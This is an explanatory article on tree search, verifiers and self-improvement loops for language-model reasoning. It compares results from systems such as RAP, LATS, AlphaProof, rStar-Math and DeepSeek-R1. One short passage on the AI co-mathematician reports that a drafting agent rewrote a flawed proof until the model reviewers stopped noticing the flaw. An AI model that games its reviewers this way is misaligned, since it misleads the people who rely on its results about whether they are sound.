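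On GSM8K, a state is the set of quantities worked out so far, and an action is a sub-question about one more quantity. The program samples several answers to each sub-question. The reward for the step then has two parts. The first, r₁, is the model's own rating of whether the sub-question is helpful. The second, r₂, is the share of the sampled answers that agree with the commonest one, which amounts to a small self-consistency vote inside the node. RAP combines them as

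r = r₁^α × r₂^(1 − α)

where α sets the relative weight. With α at one half, a sub-question rated 0.9 whose answers agree only 40% of the time earns √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

RAP's backup mixes the two kinds described above. The program averages the rewards along each continuation that the search has found from a step, and the highest average becomes the step's value. A continuation with rewards 0.6 and 0.6 therefore beats one with 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging prevents a long solution from scoring well merely because it has more rewards to add up.

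RAP's gain over voting on GSM8K was modest. One chain-of-thought answer was right 29.4% of the time, and a vote among ten was right 46.8%. Ten rounds of RAP reached 48.6%, or 51.6% when the program also combined the answers from different rounds. Comparing ten rounds with ten samples favors the tree search, because each round uses more compute than a sample, proposing several sub-questions per step and answering many of them more than once.

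RAP did much better on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver has to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. The table shows the share of test cases solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans right | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
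| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

A six-move problem can have up to 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences, so finding a plan within 20 rounds in 42% of cases takes good guidance. Hao and colleagues describe a case in which LLaMA first proposed putting the orange block on the red one, which met one of the two goals but blocked the other. RAP made the same mistake in its early rounds, then tried other branches and found a working plan.

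Some of that guidance came from ordinary code. In Blocksworld, the program listed the legal moves and rewarded each predicted state for the number of goal conditions it met. The one-pass baselines had neither aid, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't separate the effect of search from the effect of the puzzle knowledge built into the code. LLaMA still had to predict correctly where the blocks ended up, since no program checked its predictions during the search.

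### LATS: judging after the environment responds

Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, puts real feedback into the tree. When the core model proposes an action, the environment carries it out and the node records what came back. Only then does the core model rate the node. The program combines this rating with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action:

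value = λ × model's rating + (1 − λ) × agreement

When an attempt fails, the core model also writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts. Later rounds therefore use this text as well as the statistics from earlier rounds.

For programming, each node is a complete draft, so the search skips simulation. The core model writes four tests per problem, and a program's reward is the share it passes. The search runs for up to eight rounds of five programs each, then submits the highest-scoring program to the benchmark's own tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, this raised GPT-3.5's pass rate from 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting to 83.8%. GPT-4's rose from 80.1% to 92.7%.

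Running a program gives reliable evidence of what the code does, but less reliable evidence of whether it does what the user asked for, because the core model also wrote the tests. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year could write both the faulty function and a test that counts 1900 as a leap year.

Other LATS results rest on stronger assumptions. In its experiment on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, LATS received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct, which few users have. It answered 63% of the questions, compared with 32% for a single attempt by an agent without search. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS bought an item that met every requirement in 38% of the tasks, compared with 28% for one attempt and 32% for the best of 30. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as a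 limitation, and a real shop may not take an item back.

### AlphaProof: a proof checker decides

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the search. Each node is a Lean state, meaning the facts available and the goals still to prove, and each branch is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean then executes each tactic and computes the next state exactly, whereas in RAP the core model predicts it.

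The second problem of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives a simple example. It supposes that a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two main tactics, so its path through the tree is two branches long. One tactic adds a standard inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, which bounds the product of powers by a² + b² + c² + d². The other closes the goal by calling an automatic routine for inequalities with a few hints.

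AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so the network's estimate for a node is roughly minus the number of tactics still needed. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, as induction does with a starting case and a step from each case to the next. At an ordinary node the search needs one tactic that works, but after a split it has to prove every subgoal. Hubert and colleagues therefore take the minimum of the subgoals' values at a split. If one subgoal needs 3 tactics and the other 10, the value is −10 rather than the sum, −13.

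Chess has a fixed list of legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any line of text, so AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time from the network. It samples more at nodes the search visits often.

The network's estimate only steers the search, while Lean's kernel, a program that checks completed proofs, accepts or rejects the result. A bad estimate can waste time or make the search miss a proof, but it can't get a false proof accepted. In RAP, by contrast, a confident mistake by the core model can become the final answer. The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so someone still has to translate the problem correctly. Human experts did this for the test problems.

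More search helped AlphaProof much more in some subjects than in others. The table shows the share of past non-geometry IMO problems it solved. A TPU is a Google chip for machine learning.

| Average computation per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| With extra training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
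| With extra training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

The second row uses 360 times as much computation as the first. Number theory gained almost 23 points and combinatorics about two. In the last two rows, AlphaProof changes the network's weights in addition to searching. For a hard problem, it generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains the network on them.

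Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, reaching silver-medal standard. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the competition, though the computation took days. Like AlphaGo Zero's, its network had learned from its own searches, in this case on about 80 million formal problems, so it was far from an off-the-shelf language model. By the end of training, the network needed only 300 simulations per problem to solve about 30% of the past IMO problems it was tested on, which earlier versions couldn't do even with vastly more search.

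### Counting the computation

These systems are hard to compare on cost. Hao and colleagues count rounds, Zhou and colleagues count nodes and tokens, and Hubert and colleagues count chip time. Wei and colleagues propose that every study report four quantities: computation by the core model, computation by the model that scores, the cost of verification such as running tests, and elapsed time. For the first three they give an approximate total per problem:

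C ≈ 2 × P_policy × T_policy + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + C_verify

Here P is a model's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. "Policy" refers to the core model and "eval" to the scoring model. The factor of 2 is there because a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

A core model with 7 billion parameters uses 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations to process 20,000 tokens in a search. A scoring model of the same size that reads all of that text once uses the same number, so scoring accounts for half the computation, not counting any tests. Wei and colleagues found that using 20–30% of the computation for scoring gave robust gains across studies. Using a quarter of the computation for scoring in this example would require a scoring model a third of the size, or one of the same size that reads a third of the text.

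The formula covers only inference and leaves out training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main phase. The published inference figures also need careful reading. Zhou and colleagues report that LATS used fewer tokens than RAP on HotPotQA, about 173,000 against 176,500, but they counted only successful searches. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues list fewer prompt and generated tokens for tree-of-thoughts than for 100 chains of thought, yet a higher cost, $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47. Those entries can't all be right if the same token prices apply to both methods.

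## Which part of the loop produces the gain?

A score for a whole loop doesn't show how much the core model, the verifier and the search procedure each contributed. Researchers can find out by removing or replacing one part and leaving the rest unchanged. In most experiments of this kind on puzzles and scheduling tasks, the gain seems to come from the verifier. The large systems of 2025 and 2026 are much harder to analyze this way, because their builders usually changed several things at once.

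### Taking away the feedback

A popular kind of loop has the core model criticise its own answer, puts the criticism into the next prompt and repeats. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) took such a loop apart in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains:

- the Game of 24, with the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used for tree-of-thoughts;
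- graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match;
- Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle;
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with disguised names, so that an action might be called "succumb".

First, GPT-4 judged its own answers for up to 15 rounds. Next, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound verifier: a mathematics library for the Game of 24, a short program for graph colouring that checks every link, and a standard plan checker for the other two. Finally, they dropped the feedback and the history, and the program sent the same prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer or the tries ran out.

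| Domain | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Sound verifier, reply is only "wrong" | Sound verifier, reply names the first error | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

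Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse in three of the four domains. The sound verifier improved it in all four, but in three of them the feedback hardly mattered, since repeating the prompt for 25 tries did at least as well as 15 rounds of detailed feedback. The additional tries take little extra compute because the repeated prompt stays the same length, while a prompt that carries the whole history grows every round. With only 100 problems per domain, gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

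Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come in large part from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. This fits three domains better than it fits Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 87% when told the first action that failed, against 72% with 25 tries without feedback.

Sampling more answers without a verifier barely improved the scores. A self-consistency vote among 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% in the four domains, nearly the same as a single answer.

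GPT-4 failed as a verifier mainly by rejecting right answers, whereas the earlier formula for a fallible verifier assumed that it errs only by accepting wrong ones. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions in graph colouring and 100 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld. The loop then discarded the right answer and continued to a later, usually worse one. GPT-4's overall accuracy as a verifier in Mystery Blocksworld was still 79.6%, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, since 397 of the 500 plans were wrong.

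The core model still sets a limit. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving each Game of 24 puzzle on each try, 25 tries with a sound verifier would solve about 72% of the puzzles. The actual figure was 42%, so there must be many puzzles that GPT-4 almost never gets right.

### Scheduling with a panel of checkers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose this division of labour as a general design, which they call LLM-Modulo. They argue that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves but are useful as broad, approximate sources of knowledge. In LLM-Modulo, the core model proposes a plan and external verifiers accept or reject it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model can also help write the verifiers.

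Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*. Programs called critics checked each plan's format, then constraints such as flight times or clashing meetings. If they found errors, the next prompt included the plan and the errors, for up to ten rounds. Each table cell gives the accuracy of one direct answer, then that of the loop.

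| Core model | Travel itineraries | Multi-city trips | Meeting friends | Calendar slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop helped every model on every task, but some models gained more than others. On multi-city trips, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when each gave one answer, but more than three times as well when both used the loop. Accuracy on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do with a verifier.

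Unlike any prompting technique, the loop guarantees that it returns only plans the critics approve, but the value of that guarantee depends on the critics. Gundawar and colleagues mostly used the benchmarks' own checking code, which a person planning a real trip won't have, although they found that GPT-4 Turbo could write critics that worked as well after small repairs. In the meeting task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but as they describe it, the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible, so a feasible plan to see just one friend would pass.

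Feedback mattered somewhat more here than in Stechly and colleagues' puzzles. On calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini, a bare "this doesn't work" did consistently worse than full feedback, though naming only the first problem did about as well as listing them all. One likely reason is that Gundawar and colleagues ran every model at a setting that removes most sampling randomness. Resending the same prompt would have produced much the same plan, so the feedback also had to create variation between attempts.

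Two other changes made a larger difference. Asking for several plans at each round and exploring them as a tree raised calendar accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, though it also meant more candidates to check. On travel itineraries, ordinary code made the problem smaller by deleting options that the critics had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini only from 12.2% to 12.7%.

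### How accurate a verifier a tree search needs

In all of these experiments the verifier was either sound or very poor. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) filled in the range between in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* They kept one core model, CodeLlama-13B, and had it write database queries and short programs for the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They then compared three procedures:

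- re-ranking, which is best-of-N sampling with five samples;
- iterative correction, which revises the best answer for up to ten rounds;
- a form of Monte Carlo tree search that builds the program a line or a clause at a time.

To control the verifier's accuracy, the program looked up the right answer, computed the true score, and inverted it in a chosen fraction of cases. Re-ranking improved steadily as the verifier became more accurate. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. Tree search did worse than both when the verifier's accuracy was 80% or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform them.

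A plausible reason is that re-ranking uses the verifier only once, at the end, while tree search uses it at every step. If a search had to get five judgements in a row right, it would succeed 33% of the time with an 80% accurate verifier and 59% of the time with a 90% accurate one. A real search can recover from some wrong judgements by returning to a branch. But Chen and colleagues scored each step by the best of its simulated completions, so one overrated wrong program could make a bad step look good.

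Real models mostly fell short of 90% accuracy. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database questions and 94% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B, judging the kind of programs it writes, scored between 49% and 62%, where chance is 50%. Showing the verifier the result of running the program improved accuracy by up to 30 points on database queries and 8 on arithmetic. In the end-to-end tests, tree search was still only negligibly better than re-ranking and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

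The 90% threshold comes from one small model, five samples and three datasets, and may differ in other settings. Some of the instability also comes from the search procedure. Even with a perfect verifier, tree search missed 25 problems in one dataset that iterative correction solved. In 12 of them, it picked the wrong branch among several with equal scores. This happens easily early in the search, when nothing has succeeded and every branch scores zero.

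In their survey, Wei and colleagues list three situations in which search isn't worth its cost:

- The verifier's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, so more search leads to overoptimisation.
- The problem is short or easy, so that extra computation goes into overthinking it.
- Checking takes up so much of the budget that little is left for exploring.

They recommend re-ranking or a small self-consistency vote in these cases, and say search rarely helps much with open-ended writing. For mathematics and programming, they report typical gains of 10–40% from tree search. They measure these gains against a single greedy answer, which takes far less compute than a search, so the figures overstate how much tree search improves on best-of-N sampling. Their first condition is also based partly on Chen and colleagues' experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm that experiment.

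### Leaving the search to ordinary code

Tree-of-thoughts calls the core model at every node, both to propose steps and to rate them. AutoToS, the system Cao, Katz and colleagues present in *Automating Thought of Search*, calls it only before the search begins, to write two functions for a whole class of problems. The successor function lists every state reachable in one step, and the goal test checks whether a state is a solution. A plain breadth-first or depth-first search then uses these functions to solve each problem in the class.

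Unit tests catch mistakes in the two functions. For the Game of 24, the goal test must accept a state containing only 24 and reject one containing 24 and 1, where the player still has a number to use. From 6 and 4, the successor function must produce 24, 2 and −2, among others. When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing case and asks for a correction, with a limit of 19 calls per domain.

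The resulting code reached 100% accuracy in all five domains that Cao and colleagues tried: Blocksworld, the Game of 24, small crosswords, a set of logic questions and the box-pushing game Sokoban. GPT-4 inside tree-of-thoughts had solved 74% of its Game of 24 puzzles, using thousands of tokens on each. The comparison is uneven because AutoToS used newer models and people provided its tests, but it shows that for these puzzles the core model only had to supply the rules. The method needs a problem whose rules fit into a short program and a search small enough to finish, here within ten minutes.

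### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies search to problems with far too many possibilities to try them all. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
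3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator compiles, runs and scores each new program.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to the database, with rules that preserve some variety, and goes back to the second step.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the discovery happens entirely at inference time, with no training on the target problem. Any improvement from the first program to the last must therefore come from the loop, using abilities the core model already had.

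Mathematicians often use AlphaEvolve to run one search inside another. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this "search mode", in which the evolving programs are themselves search programs. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best mathematical object it finds. The compute-heavy model calls go into designing a good search, which lighter computation then carries out.

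The evaluator is also where people contribute most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. When the final result is compared with the bare model, the gain attributed to the scaffold includes the effect of the experts' work.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and provides the missing ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time. It used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, as the core model throughout. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score. Removing the rules that keep the pool of programs varied also reduced performance.

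With 26 circles, a naive baseline using the same model matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. A simple scaffold was therefore enough for this coding task, and the extra machinery only saved computation. The result covers one optimisation problem with an exact score, so it is little evidence about tasks such as repairing a large piece of software.

*CodeEvolve* also ran the same scaffold with two of Google's larger Gemini 2.5 models. They did no better than the small model at packing circles in a square. At packing 11 hexagons, where lower scores are better, Gemini scored 3.938 and the small model 4.028, compared with AlphaEvolve's published 3.930. The choice of core model mattered on some of these problems but not others, even though all had exact evaluators.

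### Records set by whole systems

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a loop for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses. The loop draws up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image and some from code that the model writes. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates' reasoning together and picks two answers.

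The system solved 72.9% of the benchmark's semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% at $15.72. Land's abstract also compares it with "Gemini 3 Pro" at 54.0%, but the results table shows that this entry is also a refinement loop, built around the model by the company Poetiq. The cheapest strong entry was GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, which solved 52.9% at $1.90 per task.

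Land had the full records only for a run on the public tasks, which contain 167 test grids. His figures separate the candidates from the judges:

| Way of choosing from the same candidates | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Submitting the two commonest answers | 120 |
| Judges pick among the candidates | 127 |
| Judges may also combine candidates into a new answer | 128 |
| Perfect choice among the candidates | 144 |

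A simple vote alone would have solved 72% of the grids, and the judges added eight more, or about five percentage points. Most of the lead over a single model therefore seems to come from the large and varied pool of candidates, though this is only a rough inference because the single models' scores are for different tasks. Variety did matter. Of the 130 grids for which the system drew all 29 candidates, 15 had correct answers from only one of the three sources (seven from code, six from images and two from text).

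These judges helped, whereas GPT-4 had done harm when judging its own puzzle answers. The judges used a much newer model and compared many complete attempts instead of accepting or rejecting one. Being allowed two guesses also helped them. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and a single candidate was right. The judge's explanation shows that it couldn't tell how the puzzle's rule treated the edge of the grid, so it submitted one answer for each possibility.

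A full run cost about $2,400, so Land mostly reanalysed one run instead of rerunning the system with parts removed. He tuned the system on the public tasks, where it scored 76.1%. The drop to 72.9% on the semi-private tasks could come from that tuning, from interface failures during the run, or from the loss of code tools, which OpenAI's privacy settings disabled. He expects such a system's lead over its best single model to shrink as models improve, and reports that newer releases had already narrowed that lead at a fraction of the cost.

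*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that changes even more at once. Its agents divide up a research problem, search the literature, write code and review one another's drafts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark without letting the developers see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

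Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to the parallel lines of investigation, the required reviews and the tools. The comparison can't separate the effects of these features from one another or from other differences. Epoch AI normally runs models in its own harness, with a Python interpreter and a hard token limit. The co-mathematician used its own tools, had no token limit and could work for 48 hours. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system than the base model. A fairer test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tools and computation in a simple loop.

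The verifier consists of reviews written by language models, and it had predictable weaknesses. Sometimes a drafting agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument kept rewriting it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Other times the agents never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with every revision. Zheng and colleagues call the first problem relatively rare, and they had only partly contained the second.

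## Can the search move from the loop into the model?

The search can partly move into the model. A developer can run a search loop over many problems, keep the best results and train the core model on them, so that the next version is more likely to produce such results in one pass. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches in this way. Reinforcement learning on checked answers has a similar effect without an explicit tree, and it has produced models that try, check and abandon approaches within a single answer. Developers still wrap hand-written loops around these newer models to get the highest scores.

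### Distilling best-of-N into one sample

Best-of-16 sampling takes 16 times as much compute as generating a single answer, for every query. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use that extra compute during training instead. The method calculates how often best-of-N sampling would return each possible answer, then trains the model until a single sample follows the same distribution.

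The starting point is the reference distribution π_ref, the probabilities the core model gives to its possible outputs before any selection. Let p(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than answer y. If the model rarely gives the same answer twice, best-of-N returns y with probability of about

π_BoN(y) ≈ π_ref(y) × N × p(y)^(N − 1)

With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely (8 × 0.9⁷), and one that beats 50% becomes a sixteenth as likely (8 × 0.5⁷).

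Training combines two objectives. The first is to imitate the answers that best-of-N selected, which on its own can leave the model spreading its probability too widely. The second rewards the model's own samples according to how they rank against samples from the reference model, and it can narrow the model to a few answers. In a test on summarising text with N = 8, the combination brought the model close to the target on both counts.

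Sessa and colleagues then repeat the process with a small N. Best-of-2 sampling from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original, so M rounds are equivalent to best-of-2^M. With a sound verifier and perfect training, four rounds of best-of-2 would raise the core model's single-sample success rate on the leap-year function from 20% to 36%, then 59%, 83% and 97%, which is the rate best-of-16 gives the original model.

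### One cycle of rStar-Math

BOND distils a choice among finished answers. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, distilled a tree search at Microsoft Research Asia. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and 747,000 problems with known final answers. A typical cycle went as follows:

1. The program ran Monte Carlo tree search on each problem, usually for 16 rounds. At every step the core model proposed several continuations, each a line of reasoning with matching Python code, and the program discarded any whose code failed to run.
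2. When a round reached a final answer, the program compared it with the known one and passed +1 or −1 back to every step on the path. A step on three successful paths and one failed path therefore had an average value of 0.5.
3. For each problem, the program kept the two correct solutions with the highest average step values.
4. Guan and colleagues trained the core model on those solutions as ordinary text.
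5. They also trained a verifier on pairs of steps, one that had led to a right answer and one that had led to a wrong answer. It learned to score the better step higher, which is easier than predicting an exact value for each.
6. The new core model and the new verifier ran the search in the next cycle.

After four cycles, the search had found correct solutions to 90% of the training problems, up from 60% in the first. The share of olympiad-level problems solved rose from 21% to 81%, helped by up to 128 extra rounds on the hardest ones. Guan and colleagues inspected 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the recorded answers to 19 were wrong.

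The table shows the core model's accuracy after each cycle, alone and inside the search loop. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Cycle | MATH, one pass | MATH, with search | AIME 2024, one pass | AIME 2024, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | | 0.0% | |
| 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
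| 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

By the third cycle, the model answering in a single pass had matched the first cycle's search on MATH. It never matched the second cycle's search. On AIME, the final model still solved nearly twice as many problems with the loop as without it.

The search produced better training data than plain sampling. When Guan and colleagues trained the same starting model on solutions from the search, it scored 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME, compared with 72.4% and 10.0% when they trained it on correct solutions sampled at random from the third-cycle model.

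The claim in rStar-Math's abstract that it works "without distillation from superior models" needs qualifying, because a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran the search in the first cycle. That model scored 75.3% on MATH, compared with 58.8% for the small model at that point. GPT-4 also wrote some of the problems.

Most of the loop's improvement came from the verifier. With the core model frozen after the first cycle, replacing the first verifier with the fourth raised the loop's MATH score from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing the core model with the fourth-cycle version then added only 2.4 points. The three further cycles of distillation helped the model much more when it was used without the loop, raising its score by 8.8 points.

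*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-improvement" as any automated process in which a model's earlier outputs supply training signals for later updates, even if other models act as teachers or verifiers. rStar-Math qualifies under this definition despite the outside help.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on the tree

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried much the same method and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on its reasoning model, describes prompting a model to divide its answers into steps, searching over the steps with MCTS, and training both the model and a value network (which estimates how promising a partial answer is) on the results. The researchers ran into two problems when they scaled this up. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when they limited the branches at each node,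 the search got stuck in poor regions. The search also relied on the value network at every step, and training one accurate enough to keep the cycle improving was too hard.

DeepSeek's report says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. rStar-Math avoided some of the difficulty by working only on mathematics, filtering steps by running code, and training its verifier on comparisons. DeepSeek wanted a method for reasoning in general, where it is often unclear what counts as one step.

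What worked for DeepSeek was simpler. For each question the model wrote 16 complete answers. A program checked each one, by comparing the final result with the known answer in mathematics or by running tests on code, with a further reward for correct formatting. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

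Ignoring the formatting reward, if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning runs a sampling loop with a verifier during training. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. Earlier training runs with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models had failed because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Small models did better by imitating the large one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had produced with R1 scored 92.8% on MATH and 55.5% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. rStar-Math's 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower, 90.0% and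 53.3%, with a search over 64 solutions. R1 was a far stronger teacher than any rStar-Math used, so the comparison favours the Qwen model.

### Hand-written selection against learned reasoning

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison between a hand-built search and a learned one. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The system combined a version of the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had trained further on programming, with an elaborate selection procedure:

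1. The program split each problem into its scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 solutions per subtask.
2. The model wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs and further code to check that the inputs were valid.
3. The program grouped solutions that gave identical outputs on all the inputs.
4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then submitted up to 50 solutions, the limit for human contestants.

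The system scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same model would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had generated enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure missed many of them.

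OpenAI later ran o3, a successor with more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. The program drew 1,024 samples per problem from one plain prompt and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. This scored 395.64. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, the ratings were:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
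| o1-ioi, no selection | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

Hand-written selection gained o1-ioi about 400 points, mostly from the simple filter on public tests. Further training added more points than the whole procedure did. OpenAI's researchers say that o3 learned part of the procedure in training. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program, slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

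The model and the strategy changed at the same time, however, so the experiment can't show how much o1-ioi's procedure would have added to o3. OpenAI had removed the most intricate hand-written part, but the IOI result still depended on an outer loop. The program drew over a thousand samples, used length of work as a crude score, and relied on the contest's grader to find the best of 50 submissions.

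### Backtracking inside one answer

DeepSeek's report includes an example in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero is asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation. After more working, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts over from the original equation, again squaring both sides first.

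During training, the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's answers rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and rose sharply after about step 8,000. These counts are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the answers were also growing longer, and the researchers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens, and a vote among 16 of its answers hardly improved on that, although it used more tokens in total than R1. Later parts of R1's answer can correct earlier ones, which independent samples can't do for one another. R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from under 7,000 on easy ones to over 18,000 on the hardest, which is a learned version of a loop's stopping rule.

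DeepSeek's researchers consider this search, and write of "in-context search abilities". In the usual sense of comparing candidates, o3 searches when it writes two programs, runs both and fixes whichever is wrong, although ordinary code outside the model still executes the programs. R1-Zero's return to its equation is a more doubtful case, because rereading one's own working is a poor check and the second attempt began like the first.

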